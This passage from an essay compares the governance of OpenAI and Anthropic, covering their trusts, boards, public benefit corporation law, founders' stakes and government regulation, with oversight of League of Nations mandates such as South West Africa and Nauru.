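| Who can remove it or end the arrangement? | The rules named nobody; the General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate in 1966 | A court, if an attorney general sues | The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust |

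OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trustees oversee the companies that build AI, much as the Permanent Mandates Commission oversaw the countries that governed the mandates. They can dismiss directors, whereas the Commission could not dismiss anyone. On paper, this makes them much stronger supervisors than the League had.

Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to a person just because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit and purpose, and they need 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At a value of $1.5 trillion, 2 per cent of Anthropic would be worth $30 billion, so its flotation allowed many more people to sue by lowering the threshold to $2 million. But someone who owns no shares can sue only for an injury of their own, much as Ethiopia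 and Liberia could not sue over South Africa's treatment of the people of South West Africa.

The two attorneys general can act for OpenAI's beneficiaries, whereas the people of South West Africa had no such official. The open letter of 2025 was in effect a petition to them, and it achieved more than most petitions to Geneva. But the campaigners were well connected, and the attorneys general answer to only about 40 million people, half of one per cent of humanity.

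Inspection is mostly internal at both companies. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well OpenAI is governed because it has to publish little. Anthropic's safety committee consists of two directors whom the Trust appointed. Because the Trust controls the board, Anthropic is exempt from a Nasdaq rule that independent directors must choose board candidates. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that chooses them. Anthropic declined to comment.

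Both companies answer the question about profit by saying where the money will go. OpenAI told California that a large stake in the company would give its charitable foundation more resources. That is true, but the stake also gives the foundation a reason to want the company to grow quickly. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Aprill finds it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

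Anthropic separates its trustees from the money more cleanly, but its founders, who have more say over the company, own large stakes. By Lichtenberg's figures, each has about 240 million shares, which would be worth roughly $21 billion at the valuation Reuters expected. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent, which would leave each with about $4 billion. Anthropic has also put about 5 per cent of its stock into a fund for public benefit. Nauru's trustees made no comparable promise about the island's phosphate. But the founders still gain influence from making fortunes they plan to give away.

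OpenAI has already shown how hard it can be to use a power of removal. On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal power to decide who ran the company, but it could not make its decision hold. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety, so this was not a defeat over the charity's mission.

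### Where the companies differ from mandatories

OpenAI and Anthropic do not govern anyone. They cannot tax or imprison their critics, or bomb villages from the air. Most of the worst abuses under the mandates depended on such powers, so a large part of the warning from the mandates' record does not apply to these companies. The companies also don't claim that humanity is unfit to govern itself, which was Article 22's premise about the peoples under mandate.

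The companies do vouch for their own fitness. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan, quotes the share filing's description of the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Article 22 similarly entrusted peoples to nations that "can best undertake this responsibility". The companies might also become more like governments. Anthropic expects AI to have "tremendous and potentially decisive influence" over human affairs, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). If Anthropic is right, whoever controls the most capable systems could have power over people without holding territory.

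Another difference is that the companies' owners and staff are part of humanity. The officials who ordered the Bravo test did not live on Rongelap, but an AI disaster that killed everyone would kill the people who caused it, so they have a strong reason to avoid the worst outcomes. This is much less reassuring about harms that fall on particular groups, such as the poorly paid workers in Kenya and Colombia who, Lobo notes, process data for AI companies. And someone with billions of dollars at stake may still accept a risk to everybody that most people would refuse.

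Customers can also leave an AI company. A dissatisfied ChatGPT user can try Claude, but a Samoan who disliked New Zealand's administrator could not choose another. Being able to switch protects users against high prices and bad service. It does nothing for people who never signed up, such as a worker whose employer replaces them with AI.

Competition can also make safety worse. In the ABC News article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks whether American companies will rethink their safeguards as rivals offer models with fewer limits. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow down much unless the whole industry does. This is a serious argument, because a company that stopped alone might let a less careful one take the lead. But it is also dangerous, because it can justify almost anything. The United States used the Soviet threat to argue that nuclear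 tests in the Marshall Islands served the good of all mankind.

It might be fairer to compare these companies with ordinary ones, which make no promise to humanity. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed things other than price. This is a real advantage, and it would be unreasonable to criticise a company for promising more than its competitors. But the company also decides how to measure the benefit, just as mandatories could decide how to measure "well-being and development" under Article 22.

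The most important difference is that governments have legal authority over the companies. A mandatory made the law in its territory and could mostly ignore the League. OpenAI had to negotiate with two state officials before it could restructure, and it changed its plan. Families and others have sued it over safety, and the European Union regulates its products. None of this requires the company's consent, whereas South Africa obstructed the United Nations for decades by refusing its consent.

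These checks work best for people who live where the companies do business and whose governments are strong enough to regulate them. Chatham House notes that African countries have often had to choose between American and Chinese technology. People in those countries are among the beneficiaries that both companies name, but they cannot vote in California, Delaware or the European Union.
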